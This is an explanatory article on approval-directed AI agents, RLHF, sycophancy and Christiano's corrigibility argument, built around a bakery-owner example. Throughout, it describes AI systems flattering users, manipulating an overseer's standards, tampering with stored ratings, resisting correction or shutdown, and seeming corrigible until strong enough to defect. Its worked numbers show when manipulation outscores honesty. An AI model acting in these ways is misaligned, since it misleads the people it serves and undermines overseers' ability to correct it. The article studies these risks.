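# Approval-directed agents and how seeking approval can turn into flattery

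## Ratings, overseers and corrigibility: the background

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking carefully about it, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue a goal of their own. The overseer can be one person or a group with assistants. The design depends on the overseer's judgment, and most of the debate about it concerns the different ways a system can get a high rating.

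Suppose a bakery owner wants to open a second shop and asks an AI assistant to review her business plan. The plan is weak because its sales forecast assumes the new shop will match the old one's takings from the first week, and its budget leaves out the rent deposit. She will rate the review from 1 to 10, and the assistant's developer will use ratings like hers in training. A review that points out both mistakes could save her a lot of money, and she may be grateful for it, but she may also be disappointed and give it a 4. A review that calls the plan excellent does her no harm on the day she reads it, and since she hasn't noticed the mistakes, she has little reason to mark it down. It is therefore unclear whether an AI built to earn her approval will help her or only please her.

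Something close to this happened in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update "aimed to please the user". When one Reddit user pitched a gag business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.

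### How ratings become behavior

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. An agent is anything that observes a situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, usually written as π(y | x), the probability of action y in state x. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The assistant's policy therefore gives some probability to the frank review and some to the glowing one, and training shifts those probabilities. The reward r(x, y) is the score for action y in state x.

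Where an agent acts many times, later rewards have to count for something. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Take some invented figures. The frank review earns a 4 today, but the owner repairs her plan and gives the assistant a 9 at next month's session. The glowing review earns a 7 today and a 3 next month, when the landlord has asked for the deposit. With γ = 0.9 the frank review is worth 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.1 and the glowing one 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 9.7. With γ = 0 only today counts, and the glowing review wins by 7 to 4. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call optimization with γ = 0 myopic, or short-sighted.

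Most people can read two business reviews and say which they prefer, even though few could write the ideal one and nobody has a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate well-written answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues use a real comparison as their running example, in which the prompt was a question about who was president of South Africa. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another model's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the rater preferred this second answer.

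Many such choices together train a reward model, which is a learned predictor of human ratings. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, on which the chance that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between two hidden scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only the gaps matter, adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore rank responses without establishing that any of them is good. For example, if both reviews in a pair overlook the rent deposit, one of them still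 wins the comparison.

In the last stage the reward model stands in for the people. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm moves the policy toward responses with high scores. The usual objective includes a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model, typically the one produced by the imitation stage. The constant τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Many RLHF methods also treat each prompt as independent, so next month's session with the bakery owner is not included in the sum.

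The comparisons record received approval, which is the rating people give, usually after the response has had its effect on them. The reward model picks up anything that predicts those choices, so if hurried raters tend to prefer warm reviews to accurate ones, warmth will score well. Flattery doesn't necessarily originate in RLHF, however, though many papers assume it does. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models stage by stage and found that the habit was largely established before any training on preferences began.

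### Goals and correction

Christiano was looking for an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions by measuring their outcomes against a fixed objective. The standard worry about such agents is that they will protect the objective from correction. Suppose that instead of a reviewer, the bakery owner has an agent that orders stock and sets prices to maximize the new shop's first-year sales. In the spring she notices that it is selling bread below cost, and she decides to change its objective to profit. The change would lower first-year sales, which the agent uses to rank possible futures. If it can foresee the change, it will therefore rank futures in which it delays or prevents her above those in which she succeeds, even if it has no ill will or instinct for survival.

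Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) quotes the general form of this claim from Steve Omohundro's essay *The Basic AI Drives*: almost all systems will "protect their utility functions from modification". A utility function is the formula an agent uses to score outcomes. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong later cited the same idea as a reason to modify agents so that the incentive to resist modification disappears. The argument assumes that the agent has enough foresight to expect the correction and some means of preventing it, but a program that only writes reviews may have little foresight and little means of prevention.

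Corrigibility is the contrary disposition. Discussions of it often turn on a narrow behavior, such as an agent's leaving its off-switch alone. Christiano means something much wider. A corrigible AI in his sense helps its overseers

- work out whether they built the right AI, and correct the mistakes they made;
- stay informed about its behavior and avoid unpleasant surprises;
- make better decisions and get clearer about their own preferences;
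- acquire resources and keep effective control of them;
- make sure that their AI systems go on doing all of this.

In the bakery example, an assistant that stops as soon as the owner closes the window meets the narrow standard, even if it has spent the whole session praising a plan that will lose her money. She can switch it off at any time, but she doesn't know she has a reason to. Under the wider standard, the assistant would tell her about the deposit and say that its estimate of passing trade was a guess she should check. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to behave this way because overseers generally want them to.

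### Flattery, manipulation and tampering

The assistant could get an undeserved high rating from the bakery owner in several ways, not all of which are sycophancy.

Flattery leaves the owner's standards as they are and gives her a review that suits them. Praise becomes flattery when it exceeds what the situation warrants. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure this excess as max(0, P − W), where P is the praise in a response and W is the praise warranted. W rises with the quality of the person's contribution relative to what one would expect of that person, so a child who adds 5 and 5 has earned a compliment that would sound absurd to a mathematics professor. If the owner has picked a good street for her shop, the assistant can tell her so, but it would be flattering her if it called the whole plan outstanding for that reason.

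Vennemeyer and colleagues treat praise and agreement separately, since a model can contradict someone while praising them lavishly, or agree without a compliment. Most writers on sycophancy also count undeserved agreement, and this broader usage fits the bakery example better. Flattery here means saying what pleases or agrees with the evaluator when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. If the assistant objects to the sales forecast, then withdraws the objection as soon as it hears that the owner has worked on it for a year, it has flattered her without praising her. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an automatic classifier that checks for the opposite behavior: willingness to push back, holding a position under challenge, praise in proportion to merit, and frankness regardless of what the person wants to hear. OpenAI's published rules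 set a similar standard, saying its models should be "a firm sounding board" for people's ideas and work, not "a sponge that doles out praise" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025).

Manipulation means changing an overseer's beliefs or preferences by means they would object to if they understood them. Showing the owner a correct table of costs also changes her beliefs, but she would hardly object to that. Suppose instead that the assistant spends today's session persuading her that experienced founders never bother with cost forecasts. She rates the session 5. Next month, with her standards lower, she rates a shallow review 10. With γ = 0.9, manipulating her is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 to the assistant, more than the 12.1 for frankness. With γ = 0, it is worth only 5, less than the glowing review. An agent that looks ahead can therefore favor honesty or something worse than flattery,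 depending on what the owner's later ratings respond to. The line between flattery and manipulation is not sharp, because a glowing review also leaves her with a false belief about her plan, and a year of glowing reviews might well change what she expects from one.

Tampering is interference with the process that produces or records feedback, so that the recorded rating differs from the true one. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) formalizes it as a gap between the feedback a user gives and the corrupted feedback an agent observes. In the simplest case, the corruption adds a fixed amount to the feedback, as if the agent had found a button that raises its score. For example, an assistant that can write to the file where ratings are stored could change the owner's 3 to a 9 without changing her opinion.

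Uesato and colleagues use "tampering" more broadly than this. Their opening example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and optimizes for the answer. Over time it may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, or more inclined to give high ratings. They count this as tampering because the user is one of the mechanisms that generate feedback. It is more practical to call it manipulation, because the two problems need different safeguards. Locking the ratings file would stop the assistant from changing a 3 to a 9, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from convincing its owner that cost forecasts are a waste of time.

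### From the 2014 proposal to 2026

The idea has passed through several hands, and its later versions are training methods as much as philosophical proposals.

- In December 2014 Christiano proposed agents that choose actions by the rating an overseer would give on reflection.
- In June 2017 he argued that such agents would be corrigible, since overseers prefer corrigible assistants.
- In 2018 Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, presented approval direction as an answer to what he called the hard problem of wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the human evaluation it is supposed to satisfy.
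- In 2020 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind introduced decoupled approval, a training method in which the agent learns from feedback on an action sampled separately from the one it carries out.
- In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced MONA, which trains each action on its immediate reward together with an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness.
- In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tried to rescue the idea from the training schemes Christiano had built around it, and took human pride in being honest as his model.

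## How an approval-directed agent chooses an action

Christiano explained his proposal with two characters, a human overseer named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. His 2014 post survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, on a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Arthur's procedure is short:

1. List the actions available now.
2. For each action, estimate the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length.
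3. Take the action with the highest estimate.

Hugh doesn't have to do anything while this happens. Arthur estimates what Hugh would say in a rating session that may never take place. As a formula,

a* = argmaxₐ E[R(a) | what Arthur knows]

where R(a) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would settle on after long thought. The expectation E is there because Arthur can't be sure what that rating would be. A goal-directed agent with a utility function U follows a different rule:

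a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

For each action, this agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome o by that outcome's score, then adds up the results. Arthur's formula has no term for outcomes, but they still affect his choice because Hugh is supposed to rate one action above another when he expects it to turn out better. Arthur has to predict what rating Hugh would give if he thought through the consequences.

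Arthur is still maximizing something, and one could call R a utility function over actions, but approval-direction makes a practical difference. The bakery agent that orders stock to maximize first-year sales has reason to delay the owner's change to its objective. An approval-directed agent in the same job would estimate how the owner would rate delaying her changes after some thought. If she would rate it low, the agent has no separate sales target that would give it a reason to delay anyway.

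### Three ways to build Arthur

Christiano imagined a black box that did the difficult reasoning, without claiming to know what an advanced AI would look like inside. He asked how a programmer could use the box to estimate Hugh's approval.

The easiest box to work with assigns a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer describes a situation in which Hugh understands the circumstances, someone asks him to rate action a from 0 to 1, and he has a few hours to decide. The box predicts his rating for each action, and the program takes the action with the highest expected rating. The programmer can change the overseer just by changing the wording, for example from "Hugh" to "Hugh and two structural engineers".

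A much less convenient box handles only exact statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer would have to write out, as an algorithm, the approval Hugh would give on reflection. Christiano had drafted definitions of this kind and was "pretty hesitant" about them, though he found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall in between, sharing some human concepts and lacking others.

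In the hardest case, the box can only learn from rated examples. Arthur has no definition of approval and has to infer it from the numbers Hugh enters. At each time T, Arthur predicts the approval for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. He then records what his sensors report. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions Arthur considered but didn't take, and Arthur updates his predictions. Christiano was least comfortable with this version, but in a later note he called it the closest match to systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors.

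Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", meaning the ratings that Hugh enters later. This is because of how Arthur compares his options. A clever Arthur will still realize that "approval" refers to whatever number Hugh eventually types, and that he can influence that number. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its future reward, would manipulate the number.

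Suppose action X would make Hugh so cheerful that he adds 0.2 to every rating he enters, but in any mood he rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives chooses X, because the extra 0.2 outweighs the lost 0.1. Arthur chooses Y. He compares both actions using the same expectations about Hugh's future ratings, so any cheerfulness he expects raises both ratings equally and Y stays 0.1 ahead. This only works if Hugh can also rate actions that Arthur didn't take.

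Christiano added a caveat in parentheses: the result depends on Arthur's predictions about himself, since what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. The trouble appears when an action changes the order of Hugh's ratings as well as their level. Take some invented figures. Arthur can do his ordinary work or hypnotize Hugh. Hugh in his right mind would rate the work 0.8 and the hypnosis 0.1, while a hypnotized Hugh would rate them 0.2 and 1. Arthur doesn't know which Hugh will enter the ratings, because he doesn't yet know what he himself will do. If p is the probability he gives to hypnotizing Hugh, the expected ratings are

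- work: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p
- hypnosis: 0.1(1 − p) + 1p = 0.1 + 0.9p

With p = 0.1, work scores 0.74 and hypnosis 0.19. With p = 0.6, work scores 0.44 and hypnosis 0.64. The scores are equal at about p = 0.47, so whether Arthur expects to behave well or to misbehave, he has reason to do what he expects. An agent that maximized only its next reward would compare 0.8 with 1 and hypnotize Hugh, whatever it expected of itself. Christiano thought the learning version "quite a lot better than AIXI", but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

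He put more trust in two other protections. One was to keep each action too small to carry out a whole takeover by itself. The other was a more careful definition of the rating, which he gave later that month in a follow-up, Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. It defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if he were asked about the action instead of the action being carried out. Hugh hasn't been hypnotized when he answers, so he rates hypnosis 0.1. The action itself can't sway him, although hearing about it still could.

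### How Hugh should use the scale

If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, Hugh could rate the best action 1 and every other action 0, and Arthur would in effect be following instructions. When Arthur has to guess, the size of the ratings matters as well as their order. Christiano illustrated this with an example about a bridge.

Arthur is deciding whether to drive across it. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will collapse, and he also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a detour, and Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other. If the bridge is sound, driving across is best, and if it isn't, the detour is best. The expected ratings are

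- driving: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives. Hugh rates a needless detour as low as a fall into the river, so Arthur chooses the action most likely to be the best one.

Christiano's remedies change what Hugh rewards. Hugh can make the ratings reflect the stakes by rating driving onto a bridge that collapses very badly and penalizing too much caution only slightly. Say he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.999 to the detour, whether or not it was necessary. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now lower than the detour's 0.999. Any rating above 0.99 for the detour would have been enough, so Hugh only has to treat a detour as less than a hundredth as bad as a collapse.

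Hugh can also judge the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it. Driving across then gets a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He doesn't, so the gamble gets a low rating even in the 99 cases out of 100 where he would have crossed safely. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities he was considering. Hugh needs that understanding to tell whether Arthur knew the bridge was safe or just got lucky.

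About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argued that the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows and nothing more. He imagined an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence gives box A a 70 percent chance of being the right one. An overseer with only that evidence would approve of opening A. An overseer who could find out the truth would approve of whichever box has the diamond, but the AI would still open A, because it has to predict that approval from its own evidence. The overseer's extra knowledge doesn't change what the AI does here, but it does at the bridge, where one mistake is far worse than the other and a Hugh who knows the answer can forget to allow for Arthur's ignorance.

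An overseer who scored outcomes for a very powerful agent would have to judge whole futures, perhaps billions of years long and full of societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano thought this would require people to become "radically different and wiser". To score an action instead, a person needs the AI's evidence and enough time to think about it. Developers can collect these judgments from people and train on them, though Christiano left open whether people with AI assistants could understand everything their systems "understand".

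### The weaker of two abilities

Christiano admitted at the start that approval direction has a drawback. Arthur acts only on decisions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good those decisions can be. In chess, for example, Arthur should play good moves, but his procedure selects moves that Hugh would think are good. If the winning move sacrifices a queen for reasons Hugh wouldn't grasp even after long study, Arthur will play something else. His choices would still get higher ratings than those of any other procedure, but they wouldn't always be the best choices.

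Christiano's 2014 post gives several reasons why Hugh might want such an agent anyway. Since the ratings are hypothetical, he can oversee many copies of Arthur at once while he relaxes. The imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with the help of powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also judge much smaller decisions, such as each choice a chess program makes about which line of play to examine next, instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, and each gets careful thought, the system could play much better than Hugh.

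Steven Byrnes has doubts about how far this goes. He points out that even one person considers several plans a second, so an AI doing a useful amount of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. The real Hugh couldn't supply that many, so the AI needs a learned model of him, and things may go wrong wherever the model's judgment differs from his. The model also shares Hugh's limits. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A model of Hugh as he is now can't rate that plan, because Hugh doesn't know what the words mean. The AI then loses some ability in exchange for safety, which researchers call an alignment tax.

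Christiano's answer was to improve the overseer and the agent together. An agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly more intelligent than itself, and that one can oversee another. His bootstrapping post builds this into the definition of approval. When Hugh is asked to rate an action, he may consult Arthur. The Arthur he consults is also guided by Hugh's ratings, which Hugh may consult Arthur to make, and so on without end. The definition covers this whole chain before Arthur takes his first action, but in practice the improvement would be gradual. Hugh would rate a sample of proposed actions, and a model would learn from his ratings. Arthur would be a poor assistant at first, but as he learned, he and Hugh would together become a better overseer for his later training.

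Early overseers would have to be willing to hand over to stronger ones and able to tell an improvement from a change for the worse. Christiano expected the process to then converge on what people wanted, but he didn't prove it. A mistake that Hugh can't recognize could still pass from one round to the next.

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version of the scheme that a programmer could write, assuming a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm. The system carries out most of the actions chosen by the agent, Arthur, without review. Occasionally it instead sends a description of an action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1 with help from other agents. Training rewards Arthur for choosing the action that would score best if the operator reviewed it. A small number of reviews can therefore guide many decisions, as long as what Arthur learns from the reviewed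 cases carries over to the rest.

### Few commitments and mild failures

Christiano hoped that an approval-directed agent would be easier to correct, which would make up for the limit on its ability. Designers of a goal-directed agent may have to settle difficult questions before they switch it on, such as how to reason about infinite quantities or very small probabilities. If they choose badly, the agent may have no reason to fix the mistake. For example, an agent with odd starting assumptions about what is probable might try to make later AIs share them. An approval-directed agent would instead ask what Hugh thinks later AIs should assume. If its theory of rational choice implied that it should do something plainly repugnant, Hugh would give that action a low rating. With his approval, the agent could also change its reasoning, its design and even its overseer.

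One objection is that this only moves the difficult questions, because somebody still has to define "the user" and "upon reflection", and write software that searches for highly rated actions. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano agreed that these problems remain and are hard, but replied that a goal-directed design faces them too and that a better theory of rational agents wouldn't do much to solve them. This is a fair comparison between the designs, but approval direction still lacks a finished definition of approval.

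He also expected mistakes to do less damage. Suppose Hugh feels apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially. Arthur would merely do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that concealed the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong objective, by contrast, might work hard at the wrong thing and hide what it was doing. If Arthur turned out to be more intelligent than Hugh expected, some of that intelligence would go unused, and Hugh could fix this by trial and error.

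The reassurance is weaker when the overseer's careless ratings are biased in one direction. If the bakery owner rates reviews superficially, she may reward good news. An assistant that chooses what she would rate highest will then praise her plan, and nothing in the session will look careless to her.

### Christiano's own list of pitfalls

Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and that developers could define approval through examples. He was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without creating goal-directed behavior inside it, and he thought this was probably the most important question to pursue. For instance, Arthur might pursue accuracy as a goal in the internal calculations he uses to predict Hugh's ratings. Christiano suggested that approval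 could guide these calculations too.

If developers find an agent by searching through many candidates and testing how they behave, it might win Hugh's reported approval in every test and pursue something else afterward. Christiano compared this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but didn't make them reliably maximize it. In 2014 he thought this kind of search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later changed his mind and made it a priority either to build them this way or to find out exactly what prevented it.

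Long reflection also has risks. Hugh might think for so long that he stops caring about the real world or becomes convinced that he is living in a simulation. His ratings would then be a poor guide to what he wants now. Christiano guarded against this by imagining that Hugh reflects for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. This makes Hugh's verdict easier to predict, but also gives him less time to understand a difficult decision.

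The definition could also pick out the wrong overseer. If it accidentally described another intelligent evaluator, that evaluator would have a reason to approve of actions that looked sensible to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice and correct the error. Christiano considered this unlikely, since a failed attempt to describe Hugh would probably not describe anyone else of similar intelligence. He thought the version that learns from examples was more vulnerable, because someone other than Hugh might get access to the ratings and enter false ones. Arthur might start to obey these as soon as he expected them. In the worst case, Arthur's obedience would itself give the intruder access.

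Christiano worried less that Arthur wouldn't know what Hugh approves of. Even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to dislike actions that take control away from him. Simple misunderstandings would leave Arthur inactive, and Hugh could address deeper ones by giving a high rating to Arthur asking him first.

### Received, predicted and considered approval

So far, "approval" has referred to three judgments that can differ sharply. Received approval is the rating an overseer actually gives. Predicted approval is the rating the agent expects the overseer, as they are now, to give a proposed action. Considered approval is the rating the overseer would give after understanding the situation and thinking at length.

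The bakery example can show how they differ. All the ratings below are invented. The received ratings, for today's session and next month's, are the same figures used earlier.

| What the assistant does | Received, today and next month | Predicted | Considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a frank review | 4, then 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Gives a glowing review | 7, then 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Persuades her that forecasts don't matter | 5, then 10 | 3 | 1 |

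An assistant that maximizes received approval over both months, with a discount factor of 0.9, will persuade the owner that forecasts don't matter. An assistant that maximizes predicted approval won't do this, because she hasn't yet been persuaded and wouldn't want to be. It will write the glowing review instead, since she still doesn't know about the mistakes in her plan. An assistant that maximizes considered approval will write the frank review, because she would find the missing deposit if she spent a few hours on the accounts.

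Christiano's 2014 procedure uses considered approval, so Arthur has to predict what Hugh would conclude after long thought, which may be very different from Hugh's present opinion. Wei Dai made a similar distinction in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, a guide to Christiano's later work on training AI systems with the help of other AI systems. Dai explained that by "preferences" Christiano usually meant a person's actual preferences, such as those they might reach with plenty of time and helpful AI assistants, rather than those they would state if asked today. A reader compared this to the chess program AlphaZero, where the move its network suggests at once is like a stated preference and the move it chooses after a long search is like a preference on reflection. The comparison is helpful, but it makes reflection seem more reliable than it may be. A longer search normally improves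 a chess move, while Christiano allowed that a person might come out of long reflection selfish and opposed to their present values.

The version that learns from examples is harder to classify. Arthur predicts the numbers Hugh will type, so he is estimating received approval. Received approval matches considered approval only if Hugh thinks carefully before he types and Arthur's actions haven't already changed his judgment. Asking Hugh before the action removes one source of distortion, but it doesn't give him more time to think. Christiano acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that real training would have to rely on fairly short periods of reflection, perhaps a week of work with existing AI systems. In MONA, a person judges whether each action seems generally good (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*), which is closer to predicted approval.

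Ordinary RLHF optimizes an estimate of received approval. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) laid out a broader approach to training agents that does the same. The reward model makes predictions, but it learns from choices that raters often made without checking the facts or seeing what happened to anyone who took the advice.

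## Why approval was expected to produce corrigibility

In his June 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argued that an approval-directed agent would be corrigible without anyone adding corrigibility as a separate feature. His two main claims were that an agent that serves its overseer's wishes will accept correction if the overseer wants it to, and that an agent that is corrigible enough will become more so over time. These claims account for much of his optimism about AI alignment, because they imply that developers don't have to get an AI's values exactly right on the first attempt.

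By then Christiano was writing about a wider family of designs, which he called act-based agents. An act-based agent considers what its user wants from the next action instead of working toward a distant goal. The family includes approval-directed agents, systems that do what the user would tell them to do, and systems that infer what the user would prefer. As with considered approval, these agents are meant to follow the user's wishes on reflection, but a note titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* limits those wishes to the near future. For the bakery owner, these wishes concern today's review, not her ambition to own a chain of shops.

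### The argument step by step

Christiano didn't number his premises, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. An act-based agent takes the action that best fits its overseer's short-term preferences.
2. Those preferences cover the agent's own conduct. Overseers want it to tell them the truth, to stop when they press the off button and to let them change its objective.
3. An agent can predict these particular preferences without an accurate model of the person.
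4. The agent will therefore tell the truth, stop and accept changes, for the same reason that it does anything else the overseer wants.
5. If overseers are on average unhappy with how corrigible the agent is, it has misjudged their preferences, and it will make fewer such mistakes as it gets better at prediction.

If the bakery owner presses "stop" halfway through a review, the assistant stops because it predicts that she would rather it did. It doesn't have to treat this as evidence that the review is bad, and nobody has to reward it for stopping.

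Other researchers had tried to make agents corrigible by adding special mechanisms. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes one such design, utility indifference, which compensates an agent for whatever it loses by shutting down. If the agent expects 10 points for carrying on and 2 for shutting down, it gets an extra 8 when a human tells it to shut down, so it has no reason to encourage or prevent the instruction. But it also has no reason to repair a shutdown button that serves no other purpose, or to make sure that the human knows enough to decide whether to press it. An act-based agent would do both if its overseer wanted it to.

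Much of Christiano's argument is true by definition, since an agent that perfectly serves an overseer's preferences will be exactly as corrigible as the overseer prefers. Its substantive, factual claims are that overseers want a corrigible agent and that an imperfect agent can tell that they do.

### When accepting correction is only a means

An agent might instead accept correction because it shares the overseer's long-term aims and expects her advice to help. Christiano considered this much more fragile. Suppose an agent that manages the bakery wants the business to thrive, as the owner does, but cares slightly more about growth and slightly less about her free time. While it is learning the trade, it accepts her corrections because she knows more. A year later, she tells it to drop a plan for a third shop. Because of the small difference in their values, the agent still thinks the shop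 is a good idea and now has a reason to work against her.

The same thing can happen when an agent aims only to satisfy human values that it is still learning. The best-known design of this kind is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI assists a person and infers their values from their behavior. Carey and Everitt report that such a system has an incentive to follow a person who gives optimal instructions, but may ignore a less rational person, or ignore instructions because its starting assumptions are wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) satirizes the problem with an AI that is certain it should cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favorite color and uncertain only about what that color is.

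An act-based agent accepts correction because its owner wants it to, not as a way to reach some later result. If the owner wants it to drop the plan for the third shop now, it drops the plan, whatever it thinks about growth. Omohundro had exempted agents with preferences about their own utility functions from his claim about self-protection, but he treated this case as rather pathological. Christiano expected it to be the normal case for powerful AI, as it is for humans, and wrote that it was "very easy to implement in 2017".

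### The broad basin

Christiano claimed that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents with a wide range of starting points would all end up corrigible. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better. It will therefore help to improve its own understanding, and the improved agent will do the same.

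This matters most when an AI helps to design its successor. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, errors included, but a corrigible agent would rather build successors that share its overseer's. Suppose an assistant gets 20 percent of a bakery owner's preferences wrong. If it builds a successor with its own preferences, the successor starts with those errors and may add more. If it instead asks the owner about doubtful cases, and each new version removes half of the remaining errors, the share falls to 10 percent and then to 5. Christiano compared the usual picture of alignment to crossing a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

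The claim assumes that the agent starts out corrigible enough to be in the basin. Christiano admitted that some apparently small changes to a mind would still push it out, so developers would have to build agents in a way that made such changes unlikely.

The agent also has to know which ways of learning that its overseer would accept. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), a forum post about the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, considers an AI that is uncertain about its proper preferences and asks its creators about them. If it were powerful enough, it might take their brains apart to find out how they would answer every possible question. Christiano's agent also wants to know its overseer better, and would avoid doing the same only because it could predict that the overseer would object.

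Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Christiano's essay in 2024 and pointed out that a steep basin isn't necessarily a broad one. Partly corrigible agents may improve quickly, but developers still wouldn't know from this how likely their first attempt is to produce one. A reader of Christiano's work suspected that the broad basin contains agents that only seem corrigible, cooperating until they are strong enough to stop.

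Another reader, commenting on *Corrigibility*, imagined a series of actions that ends in catastrophe even though the overseer prefers each step to staying put. Approving each step separately wouldn't rule this out. Christiano had described his account as "not at all formal", and it contains no proof that such a series can't exist.

### Predicting that someone would object

Both of Christiano's claims depend on the agent being able to predict that its overseer would object to being misled, which he thought was easy. In *Corrigibility*, the agent judges a possible action by predicting how happy the overseer would say it made them. If an action appeals to the agent precisely because it would mislead the overseer, it shouldn't be hard for the agent to predict that the overseer would say they were unhappy with it.

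Christiano argued that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a deception that works, which takes a detailed plan and a good model of the victim. An agent that can invent such a deception should therefore be able to recognize one, and a more intelligent agent should be less likely to misjudge it. He added that developers would see plenty of evidence about this long before anyone built a superintelligence.

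Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, objected that the judgment seems easy to humans because they are judging other humans. A system that learned to predict people from the outside might settle on a different rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, under its own definition of utility. That rule could fit everyday cases and still favor an action that killed the people the system was meant to serve. Christiano replied that this would be an objectively bad prediction, one that people find comically bad, and he thought a machine could fairly easily notice that it was wrong or at least uncertain. But his case rests on an intuition about the relative difficulty of the two tasks.

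Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might learn a simple principle of deference that works well while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the principle as it became more intelligent and apply it in an extreme way. He therefore wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. Christiano instead hoped that people would supervise the individual steps of the AI's reasoning during training, so that corrigibility would become part of how it reasoned. He didn't expect the AI to consult a principle at all. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that people could state a clean and useful concept of corrigibility in advance.

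In 2018 the two argued about learning from examples. Yudkowsky expected a system trained on labeled examples of corrigible behavior to learn a boundary with odd exceptions that would show up in unfamiliar situations. He also thought that almost any competent mind would arrive at reasons not to defer, just as any competent reasoner will discover that 51 is 3 times 17 even if its trainers want it to believe that 51 is prime.

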